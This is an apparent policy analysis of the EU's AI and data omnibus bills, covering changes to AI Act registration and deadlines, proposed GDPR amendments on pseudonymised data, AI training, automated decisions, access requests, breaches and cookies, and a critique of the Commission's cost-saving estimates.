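The two bodies made their most convincing argument on registration. Ending it would have saved at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year, while the Commission put the savings from the whole proposal at between €297 million and €433 million. The public would no longer have been able to see which systems providers had exempted by their own judgement. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds. They also point out in their opinion that a deployer can use the published reasons for an exemption to check a product before buying it. The legislature kept the register but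 removed those reasons from it, so deployers will have to ask the provider for them.

The EDPB and EDPS argue that headcount is a poor measure of the harm an AI system can cause, because software scales easily. A firm with 12 employees could sell a hiring tool to thousands of employers and affect more applicants than a large company whose tool has few customers. The counterargument is that fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for a small firm, and that simplified paperwork need not make the product less safe. The law requires the same level of protection from providers of every size. Whether simplified documents are enough to demonstrate that protection will depend on the form the Commission produces.

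The two bodies suggested keeping some duties on their original date because the obligations in the postponed sections differ in nature. They were also concerned that a later start would exempt more existing systems from the rules. They had already opposed this exemption in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal.

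## The proposed changes to data protection law

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the EU's cookie rules in the data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, which it presented on the same day as the AI omnibus. The proposal is still under negotiation, and the existing rules have not changed since November 2025. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Parliament has not yet agreed its own, so the trilogues have not begun.

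People affected by high-risk AI have to rely largely on data protection and equality law until the AI Act's duties begin. The data omnibus would change some of the rights they might use, including the right to see what data a company holds about them.

### Where the negotiations stand

The Council's position, published as document ST 14756/26, is 179 pages long. Ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Two weeks later they agreed on a version with stronger protection for trade secrets, one of Germany's main demands. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany still voted against it, as did Austria and Estonia. The German government had wanted an impact assessment first. It also considered the protection of trade secrets too weak,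 according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. It keeps most of the safeguards for individual rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. The privacy campaign group noyb graded them in its *Ranking* (2026) and counted 248 from the centre-right EPP that would weaken privacy. The camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

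Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiators on the AI omnibus reached a deal six weeks after Parliament voted on its position. Even at that speed, a deal on the data omnibus would not come before spring 2027, and this time the negotiators have no pressing deadline.

| Subject | Law today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identified or identifiable person | Adds that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person | No change |
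| Pseudonymised data | No separate article on when they stop being personal | Commission may set criteria for when they stop being personal for some organisations | New article: not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |
| AI training without consent | Possible on the basis of legitimate interest, case by case | New article confirms this, with an unconditional right to object | New article confirms this, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |
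| Sensitive data left in training sets | Prohibited unless a general exception applies | New exception; company must remove what it finds unless that takes disproportionate effort | New exception for incidental leftovers; company must delete what it finds unless that is technically impossible |
| Fully automated decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed in three cases, with a looser test for contracts | Proposed change dropped in the first compromise |
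| Access requests | Company may refuse if manifestly unfounded or excessive | Company may also refuse if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests |
| Data breaches | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Report within 96 hours, only if a high risk is likely, through one EU portal | Same threshold and deadline, through national portals |
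| Cookies | Consent, with two exceptions | Rules move to the GDPR; browsers can refuse for the user | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive; six exceptions; no browser signal |

The bill also contains smaller changes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council supports a definition of scientific research with some exemptions for researchers, lighter information duties in some low-risk situations, and the use of biometric data to verify identity. The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies.

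### The SRB ruling and the definition of personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would remove some data from its protection. Much of the dispute concerns pseudonymised data, in which a company has replaced names with codes and stored the key separately. Such data are personal for whoever has the key, but it is less clear whether they are personal for a recipient who does not have it.

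The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in September 2025, in a case between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks. After Spain's Banco Popular failed, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with code numbers in place of names, and kept the key linking the two. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

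The Court ruled that coded data may fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The law firm Legance (2026) describes Deloitte as being in that position. But the comments were still personal data for the SRB, and its duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected the comments.

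The Commission wanted to write this idea into the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The proposal went further by saying that such information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission use implementing acts to set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations.

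Suppose a recruitment agency sends a research firm the coded files of 10,000 job applicants but keeps the key, so the firm cannot identify anyone. The firm then passes the files to a large employer that has many of the original applications and can match them by education and dates of employment. Under the Commission's wording, the research firm could argue that the files had never been personal data for it, even though the employer could identify many of the applicants.

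The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, three weeks after their opinion on the AI omnibus. They argued that the definition contradicted established case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes a passage saying that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to Article 41a because it would in effect let the Commission decide how far the GDPR reaches.

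Most governments had similar doubts. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that several feared the revision would be a "substantial change" to the GDPR. The Council removed it from its first compromise in February. Germany disagreed, and its *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026) calls it crucial to incorporate the SRB ruling so that data can count as anonymous for one organisation but not another.

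Keeping the old definition leaves the ruling in force. The Court was interpreting an equivalent definition in the data protection rules for EU institutions, so companies can already rely on its reasoning. But they still have no clear statement of when a recipient's means of identifying people are good enough to make the data personal.

The Council tries to provide part of that in a new Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person. If the third party gives the data to someone who can, doing so counts as processing personal data. In the example, the research firm would have to comply with the GDPR when it passed the files to the employer. A company that processes data on another's behalf is always subject to the GDPR. The EDPB is to explain what good pseudonymisation and anonymisation look like in practice.

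Accounts of the result differ in wording. Rijo writes of a "relative definition", whereas White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition. The definition is unchanged, but the new article makes the status of coded data depend on who holds them. The Council therefore accepted a good part of what the Commission wanted, with a better safeguard for data that change hands.

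### Legitimate interest and AI training

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but nobody can realistically ask millions of strangers for consent to use their old posts. Developers of AI therefore often rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing for a "legitimate interest" and involves three steps:

1. The company identifies a lawful and specific interest, such as developing a translation model.
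2. It checks that it needs the personal data for this, and could not achieve the same result with less.
3. It weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, and may go ahead only if theirs do not prevail.

How legitimate interest applies to AI training has been legally disputed. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI where appropriate, unless another law requires consent or the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The article would also require safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

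The data protection authorities saw no need for a special article. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they said in their joint opinion that if the legislature kept the article, it should clarify the balancing test and the right to object and provide for greater transparency.

The Council's second compromise, dated 15 April, explicitly rejected this article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that the compromise of 3 September restored the article. It is now Article 88bis in the Council's text, though Parliament could still remove it.

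noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the text would make almost any processing lawful if it happened in the context of AI. That would include chats and social media posts from decades ago, and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. noyb also dismisses the Council's references to safeguards and the right to object, because those rules would apply anyway.

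Cornelißen argues that the balancing test would remain because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), so a company could still fail it. This reading fits the reference better than noyb's claim that processing would automatically be lawful. But noyb has identified a real risk, because a court might assume that the legislature wrote a special article to change something, and give AI developers the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Negotiators could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the article does not affect the outcome of the balancing test.

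noyb is on firmer ground about the right to object. The Commission's version would have let people object without giving a reason. The Council refers instead to Article 21 of the GDPR, under which a person must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The Council does extend this right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, so more people could use it, but each would have a weaker claim.

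Schrems expects Google, Meta and Microsoft to gain most, since they have the largest stores of European data. Smaller European developers that train on public web pages would also get a clearer legal basis, though they have far less data of their own. noyb adds that Germany supported the AI change. This need not conflict with Germany's vote against the whole text, as its reported objections concerned other matters.

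### A language model trained on public posts

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, including health details, unless one of its exceptions applies. A legitimate interest alone does not permit such use.

Suppose a company collects 10 million public posts to train a language model. It does not want health data, but 50,000 of the posts mention somebody's health. A filter removes 98% of these, leaving 1,000. In one, Anna writes under her own name that she has epilepsy. In another, a man names his sister Maria and describes her depression.

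**Today**, the company needs a legal basis for using the posts, and can try the three-step test of legitimate interest. For the health details, it also needs an exception in Article 9. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", which may apply to Anna's post if she meant everyone to read it. It does not apply to Maria, because her brother published the information. The company cannot disregard health details that no exception covers, even if there are only a few. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the Article 9 prohibition covers a mixed set of data collected as a block if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies.

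The company should therefore filter as thoroughly as it can and delete sensitive posts when it finds them. It still has no clear legal ground for processing the ones it misses. It must normally also tell people that it uses their data, though it may publish a general notice if informing each person would take disproportionate effort.

Under the Commission's text, the company would have an exception for those 1,000 posts if it had taken suitable steps to avoid collecting sensitive data. If the company found Maria's diagnosis, it would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could leave the data in place but would have to stop the model from revealing them and keep them from third parties.

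That alternative matters after training. Deleting a post from a file is easy, but the model may have absorbed the information in it, and the surest way to remove that information is to retrain the model without the post. If retraining cost €5 million, the company would probably call the effort disproportionate and install a filter that blocks answers about Maria's health. Anna and Maria could both object to further use of their data without giving a reason.

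The exception in the Council's text would cover only sensitive data that ended up in the training set incidentally and remained there. The company would again have to delete what it found. According to Cornelißen, it could block outputs instead only if deletion was technically impossible. Retraining is expensive but possible, so on a strict reading the company might have to retrain the model. Its lawyers would presumably argue that removing one fact from a finished model is impossible in practice. It would be better for the negotiators to settle this question than to leave it to a court.

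Anna would also need a reason to object. She could say that employers might learn of her epilepsy from the model. That is a good reason, but the company could contest it.

Neither proposal would help a company that collected posts from an epilepsy forum to build a medical chatbot, because it would be seeking the health data deliberately. Article 4a of the AI Act, by contrast, lets companies use sensitive data deliberately to detect bias. Replacing Anna's name with a code would not help much either, because anyone who searches the web for a sentence from her post may find the original with her name on it. The post would therefore usually remain personal data under all three versions.

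The joint opinion recommended that the legislature clarify the scope of the exception for leftover data. The Council's limit to incidental data partly clarifies this, but it does not specify how effective a company's filter must be. A firm that removes 60% of health posts could call the remainder incidental just as easily as one that removes 98%.

### Automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may not make an important decision about a person by purely automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision and can contest it.

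The Commission rewrote this prohibition as a permission with the same three conditions. It also specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have helped an employer that receives 400 applications and uses software to reject applicants without anyone reading their CVs. Today, those applicants can argue that the automation was convenient but not necessary, because a recruiter could have read the applications. The Commission's wording would have made that argument much weaker.

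Governments removed the change from their first compromise, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and press accounts of the October position do not mention its return. If it stays out, rejected applicants will keep one of the few legal tools that apply to hiring software before December 2027. However, Article 22 generally does not help an applicant if a recruiter genuinely reviewed the software's ranking before rejecting them.

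### Access requests and the trade union study

People can ask any company for a copy of the data it holds on them without explaining why. The company may refuse or charge a fee if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that a patient could obtain a first copy of his medical records for free, even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

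The Commission proposed that a company could also refuse a request if someone abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would only have to show reasonable grounds for believing that a request was excessive. The proposal was aimed partly at people who provoke a refusal to demand compensation. Employers also complain that dismissed staff make requests mainly to put pressure on them in settlement talks, and that these requests require them to search years of e-mails.

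The same wording could affect people with a legitimate dispute. A delivery driver who suspects that an app has been giving him fewer orders since he joined a union needs the app's data to prove it. His aim is fair treatment at work, so the company could argue that he has no interest in data protection as such. An employer could make the same argument against a job applicant looking for evidence of discrimination.

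The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the trade union confederation, concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Commission had not carried out a comprehensive assessment of the proposal's impact. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reported on the study on 17 November. The headline of the report is a warning that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover, and Turki points to Uber drivers who have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

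The study predicts a proposal's effects, so it cannot show how often employers would refuse workers' requests for their data. The institute also has a clear interest in the outcome. Even so, the mechanism it describes is plausible, because workers usually want their data for reasons connected with pay, dismissal or working conditions, and under the Commission's wording an employer could cite those reasons to refuse.

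The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse requests that are "unfounded or excessive", but Cornelißen notes that its announcement does not specify how much easier. For workers, the most important point is whether a company may examine a person's motive for making a request. A limit on repeated or very broad requests would relieve employers of much of the burden without affecting the driver's single request for his own order history.

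### Data breaches

A company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under both new texts, the company would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk.

A recruiter might accidentally e-mail the names and phone numbers of 200 applicants to the wrong client, who confirms deleting the file. Under the current rule, the recruiter has to consider whether some risk remains, and many companies report such cases as a precaution. Under the proposed rule, the recruiter would almost certainly not have to report the breach. If the file contained applicants' medical certificates and had gone to an unknown address, the recruiter would probably still have to report it.

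The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline for reporting data breaches, although they represent the authorities that receive the reports. With fewer reports, authorities would have more time for serious cases, but they would lose some early warnings, for example when dozens of companies using the same software each suffer a small leak.

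The Commission and the Council disagree mainly about where companies should report incidents. The Commission wanted a single EU portal for reports under various laws, while the Council prefers one portal in each country, with an information point at EU level. The difference would matter little to a company active in one country, but one that operates in ten might still have to deal with several portals, unless the harmonised cross-border rules that the Council also promises work well. *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification* (Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues, 2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that several EU laws impose in parallel, including the GDPR and the AI Act. It suggests that meeting one such duty should count towards the others where the aims are the same.

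### Cookies

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to recognise the visitor later. Most cookie banners exist because the ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent before storing or reading cookies, unless the cookies are technically necessary to transmit a message or to provide a service the visitor has asked for.

The Commission wanted to move the rules on personal data collected through cookies into the GDPR. It also wanted to let people set a preference once in their browser and require websites to respect the browser's signal. Makers of large browsers would have had four years to add this feature. According to Rudl, it was the only part of the package that civil society welcomed.

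The Council removed the browser signal in June. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) attributes this to intense industry lobbying in which Google played a central role. Germany and France were among the countries that opposed the signal, warning of harm to the European economy.

Instead, the Council would keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and reduce the number of occasions on which websites need to ask. Besides the two existing exceptions, websites would not need consent for cookies that keep a service or device secure, or for three kinds of measurement:

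- anonymous, aggregated visitor statistics that a website collects for its own use;
- audience figures for media services, using pseudonymised data and without tracking people elsewhere;
- the performance of advertisements chosen only to match the content on the page.

A website that tracks visitors across other sites would still need consent. Visitors would be able to refuse with one click, and under the Council's text the site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany wanted three. With the browser signal, visitors would not have had to answer the consent banner at all.

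The benefits would also take longer to arrive, because the Council leaves the rules in a directive, which each country would have to write into national law within 24 months. If the data omnibus entered into force at the start of 2028, some banners might not disappear until 2030.

### The complaint from business

Business groups have criticised the Council for giving up too much of the Commission's plan. On 2 June, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the ambition to simplify had disappeared. It predicted more uncertainty for companies, stricter application of the rules and greater dependence on non-binding guidance.

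Nine days later, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued more specifically that, because of the Council's changes, companies would have to look for answers to the EDPB, whose members are the authorities that enforce the GDPR. The Council had deleted the Commission's new definition and moved to a recital the idea that identifiability depends on an organisation's actual capabilities. It had also removed the Commission's power to set criteria for pseudonymised data.

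Both complaints predate the summer's renegotiation and fit the October text less well. The Council has since restored the article on AI training and put a rule on pseudonymised data into the binding part of the law. Its text also includes the higher threshold for reporting breaches. At least one industry group had also found the Commission's original plan modest. In February, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomed it as a first step but called it "largely an administrative clean-up".

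The objection about guidance still holds. A company that buys coded training data will need to know when it can treat the data as anonymous, and the Council leaves much of that to the EDPB. The EDPB can update its guidance for new methods of identifying people more easily than legislators can amend a law, and the authorities that write the criteria will also apply them. But a small company that finds the criteria too strict would have to challenge them in court, which could take years, and follow them or risk a fine in the meantime.

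## Simplification or deregulation: the arguments and the evidence

The Commission presented both omnibus bills as simplification that would cut companies' paperwork without reducing people's protection. Many civil society groups call the bills deregulation, while some critics of the AI Act complain that the adopted law hardly deregulates. Each side can find some support in the AI omnibus, which postpones duties, shortens forms, weakens some rules and adds others.

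### The pressure before the proposal

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. Niestadt quotes the report's warning that excessive regulatory burdens can hold EU companies back against foreign rivals. Draghi asked the EU to simplify existing law and give special consideration to small and medium-sized companies and those just above that size. The AI omnibus later included relief for the slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

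Commission President von der Leyen made simplification a priority of her second term. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, says that many leaders in her European People's Party thought the legislation of her first term had gone too far. The Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, and proposed ten omnibus packages in 2025.

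The US government also applied pressure. Vice-President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Trump administration has since threatened sanctions and retaliation over European digital rules that affect American companies. Those threats concerned EU digital regulation in general, so they are weak evidence that US pressure led to any particular change to the AI Act.

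European industry made the most specific demand. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause or grace period. The Commission had been less firm in June, when Virkkunen said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late. In September Draghi himself called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

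The companies got part of what they wanted. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, and the November proposal postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months at most. Between the refusal in July and the proposal, CEN and CENELEC missed their second deadline for the standards, which gave the Commission a reason to change its mind unrelated to lobbying. But the missing standards cannot explain why the Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure AI literacy and the registration of exempt systems, both of which businesses had complained about.

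The Jacques Delors Centre cites a study by Corporate Europe Observatory that found close similarities between the proposals and the positions of large technology companies. The similarities alone do not prove that the companies influenced the proposals, since other groups wanted some of the same changes. Many national governments, for example, wanted the AI Office to take over more supervision because they lacked staff and money.

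### Who says what

The European Commission says that the amendments change how the rules work but not their purpose. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), an analysis that accompanied both bills, describes the amendments as technical and says that they preserve "the same standard for protections of fundamental rights". National leaders had asked for digital simplification in October 2025, after insisting in June that it should not undermine high standards. When the European Parliament approved the final text, it likewise said that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach remained.

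The European Economic and Social Committee, which includes employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, broadly supported the AI omnibus. In its reply, the Commission welcomed this as support for simplification that upholds fundamental rights. But the committee disagreed with the Commission's proposal that a provider's decision that its own system is exempt should remain an internal matter.

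Industry groups mostly regard the package as a beginning. DIGITALEUROPE complains that it leaves largely intact the rules that decide whether European companies can build viable businesses on data and AI. Several business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council on 12 March 2026, arguing that sectors already covered by product safety law should get their AI requirements from that law. They achieved this only for machinery. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, is more concerned with Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It argues that simplification will not reduce this dependence and wants governments to favour European suppliers in public procurement.

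Shortly before the package was published, civil society groups and trade unions demanded in a public letter an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital rights laws. EDRi (2025), a network of more than sixty groups, had already responded to the Commission's consultation, with contributions from Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others. The consumer organisation BEUC argues that the bills go far beyond the "targeted modification" the Commission promised. It objects to the delay, the changes on AI literacy and registration, and the wider use of sensitive data.

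In the consultation, consumer associations and some standardisation bodies also warned that companies may stop investing in compliance if the EU slows down. A hiring software company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing from being early, while a competitor that waited saved its money. That gives both a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the law for changing too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. In her view, the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and delaying the rules solves neither problem.

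Braun and colleagues also see faults that a delay cannot repair. Their main complaint is that EU digital laws impose similar duties without coordinating them, and they do not blame the amount of regulation. For example, a public body that uses a high-risk system may need both a fundamental rights assessment under the AI Act and a data protection assessment under the GDPR. They suggest letting compliance with one duty count towards another, creating joint procedures, or deleting the duplicate. There are also more basic problems, such as a provision in the Digital Services Act whose German version refers to very large search engines where the English refers to very large platforms.

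Raposo is largely right about the core of the high-risk rules. The provider of a CV-screening tool will face almost the same requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. The adopted law lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment, which is the kind of remedy Braun and colleagues want, but it does little else to coordinate the AI Act with the GDPR. However, the transfer of machinery to product law, the AI Office's new powers and the bans on sexual images are substantial changes, and "cosmetic" is too dismissive a word for them.

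### Where the €5 billion comes from

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also mentions another €150 billion a year, but that figure is for the separate proposal for digital business wallets and, according to the Commission's questions and answers, assumes that every company adopts them.

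The staff paper lists each saving behind the €5 billion. The annual savings for businesses add up to about €1.34 billion and the one-off savings to about €1.04 billion, for a total of €5.05 billion over three years. The AI omnibus accounts for up to €429 million a year, or €1.29 billion over three years, about a quarter of the total. Roughly half of the total comes from fewer cookie banners, and another fifth from lighter rules on switching between custom-made cloud services.

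About three quarters of the claimed savings depend on the data omnibus, which is not yet law. The Commission assumed that the measures would apply from early 2027, but the data omnibus cannot apply by then, and its final version may differ from the one the Commission costed.

The AI omnibus is law, but Parliament and the Council changed two of the four measures for which the staff paper estimated savings for businesses.

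| Measure | Estimated saving per year | How the Commission calculated it | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | A weaker duty |
| Later start for high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 34% of annual costs of €200–600 million | Fixed dates |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | Adopted |
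| Ending registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 | Registration with less information |

The two measures that survived would save between €70.5 million and €206.5 million a year, by the Commission's figures. Some of the saving on AI literacy may also remain, because companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it, but nobody has calculated how much.

### How solid the estimates are

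The estimated saving from AI literacy, the largest item, rests on a rough assumption. The Commission started with 1.65 million companies that have ten or more employees, of which 13.5% use AI. It assumed that the duty costs each company that uses AI €1,000 a year on top of the training it would provide anyway. In the Commission's survey, 36% of respondents put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and some put it much higher. The Commission chose a far lower average because large companies were overrepresented. That adjustment is sensible, but the €1,000 figure does not come from the survey. An average of €500 would halve the estimated saving.

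The estimate for the delay is more elaborate. It takes the original impact assessment of 2021, which put the yearly costs of the high-risk rules at €100–500 million for compliance and another €100 million for verification. It then asks how much more companies would pay without harmonised standards. The staff paper reports these answers:

- 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%;
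- 13.33% expected an increase of 50–80%;
- 26.67% expected an increase of 20–50%;
- the others gave no figure.

The paper gives an average of 34% without showing the calculation. One can reproduce it by taking 80% for the highest group, the midpoints of 65% and 35% for the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no figure:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

Counting missing answers as zero lowers the result. Without those respondents, the average rises to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. The sample is also tiny, with only 44 responses to the survey. The percentages correspond to whole numbers only if 15 or 30 respondents answered this question.

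The saving also looks larger because the Commission chose to count it every year for three years. A delay saves money only while it lasts, and this one lasts sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. From December 2027, the provider of a hiring tool must comply whether or not the standards exist, as it would have under the old timetable. On the other hand, the estimate covers only the extra cost of working without standards, and leaves out the ordinary compliance costs that companies also postpone.

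The figure for small mid-caps seems to contain a mistake. The paper assumes that there are 38,000 such companies, that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect a tenth of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the paper reports 1,250, which is close to the result if the 41% is left out. On the paper's assumptions, the saving would be about €1 million rather than €2.5 million. The sum is trivial compared with the others, but the error suggests that nobody checked the calculation very carefully.

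### What the estimates leave out

The staff paper calculates what businesses and authorities save but does not put a value on what other people lose. Suppose that, during the sixteen-month delay, a hiring tool rejects 500 qualified applicants because of a bias that the AI Act's data checks would have revealed. The Commission's total would include the provider's savings but leave out the applicants' lost wages.

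The Jacques Delors Centre makes this its main economic objection. It points out that the Commission's own guidance on lawmaking requires officials to weigh cost savings against indirect costs and lost benefits. It adds that businesses that prepared for August 2026 may face costs in adapting their plans, and that governments would have had to pay for the programmes that were to replace companies' AI literacy duty.

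The think tank doubts that European firms would gain most from looser rules, because large American companies have more lawyers to exploit any gaps. This argument is more convincing for the data omnibus than for the delay of the high-risk rules. The delay helps both a small German maker of hiring software and a large American one, and it probably matters more to the German firm, which has fewer people to work out what an undefined requirement means.

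Scholars also disagree about whether the AI Act holds back innovation at all. Niestadt cites research suggesting that some of its transparency requirements may hold it back. Other scholars cited in her briefing argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers", and that clear rules could increase trust and so encourage companies to use AI.

### Surveys of compliance costs and readiness

The Commission concedes that no reliable calculations exist of what the existing rules cost, since most of them did not yet apply when it wrote its proposal. Its 2021 assessment put the theoretical maximum at around €10,000 for a company that provides high-risk AI and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. Industry associations quote far higher figures, up to several hundred thousand euros for a company that starts from nothing. The associations have an interest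 in high estimates, and the Commission had an interest in low ones when it proposed the Act.

Most of the newer evidence comes from the Commission's surveys. The survey that produced the 34% figure ran for two weeks in September 2025 among signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. About half of the respondents had more than 750 employees. 75% named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as difficulties, and 52.5% named the late standards. Because these companies had volunteered to prepare, they probably knew more about the Act and were further ahead than most.

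By contrast, in a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, which drew 106 responses, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them as a difficulty, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and only 8% named bureaucracy or duplication. In a larger consultation that spring, 62 companies that develop AI (77.5%) called the lack of standards and other support their main obstacle.

All these results support the claim that companies needed clearer rules. They are weaker evidence for a delay, because they show what companies found difficult rather than how many could have complied by August 2026. A company may be able to follow a rule it finds unclear, and respondents who hope for a postponement have a reason to stress their difficulties. The small firms' answers support providing guidance at least as much as allowing more time.

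### A bill without an impact assessment

Before proposing an important law, the Commission normally publishes an impact assessment comparing several options and their effects. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, quoted in a European Ombudsman recommendation of November 2025, it does so for initiatives with significant economic, environmental or social effects and, "as a general rule", for everything in its annual work programme. The digital omnibus was in the 2025 programme, but the Commission published only the staff paper because it considered the amendments technical.

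That justification is hard to accept for the delay. The Commission could have compared at least three options: keeping the August 2026 start date, postponing only the duties that depend on standards, or postponing everything. Even a short comparison would have shown what applicants and borrowers would lose under each. Lack of time is a better excuse, since the original start date was less than nine months away and a full assessment could have taken up too much of that period.

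The Commission consulted widely, though quickly. Three consultations in the spring of 2025, on AI, data and cybersecurity, drew 718 responses. A four-week call for evidence on the omnibus itself drew 513, including 121 from companies that described themselves as small or medium-sized. The call closed on 14 October, and the Commission published its proposals five weeks later. According to the staff paper, stakeholders of all kinds wanted targeted changes to the AI Act and no major overhaul.

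The Commission's private meetings were much less balanced, and gave business many more opportunities to explain its problems in detail. The staff paper names 45 organisations that officials met individually while preparing the package. More than 30 are companies or business associations, including Google, IBM and Uber. Five are consumer, privacy or digital rights groups: BEUC, EDRi, Access Now, noyb and the Centre for Democracy & Technology. None is a trade union, although the bills affect software that employers use to select and monitor workers. The list does not show how often each organisation met officials or what they discussed, and civil society groups could also take part in other events.

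### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman has criticised the Commission for preparing other proposals in this way. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed three cases on 23 June 2026. They dealt with the first omnibus, which covers companies' sustainability duties, and with proposals on migrant smuggling and farm policy. In each case, the Commission had skipped an impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent.

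Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The rules did not define "urgent", so the Commission's leaders could call almost anything urgent. The Commission kept poor records of its decisions to skip steps and published its supporting evidence late. For the sustainability omnibus, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

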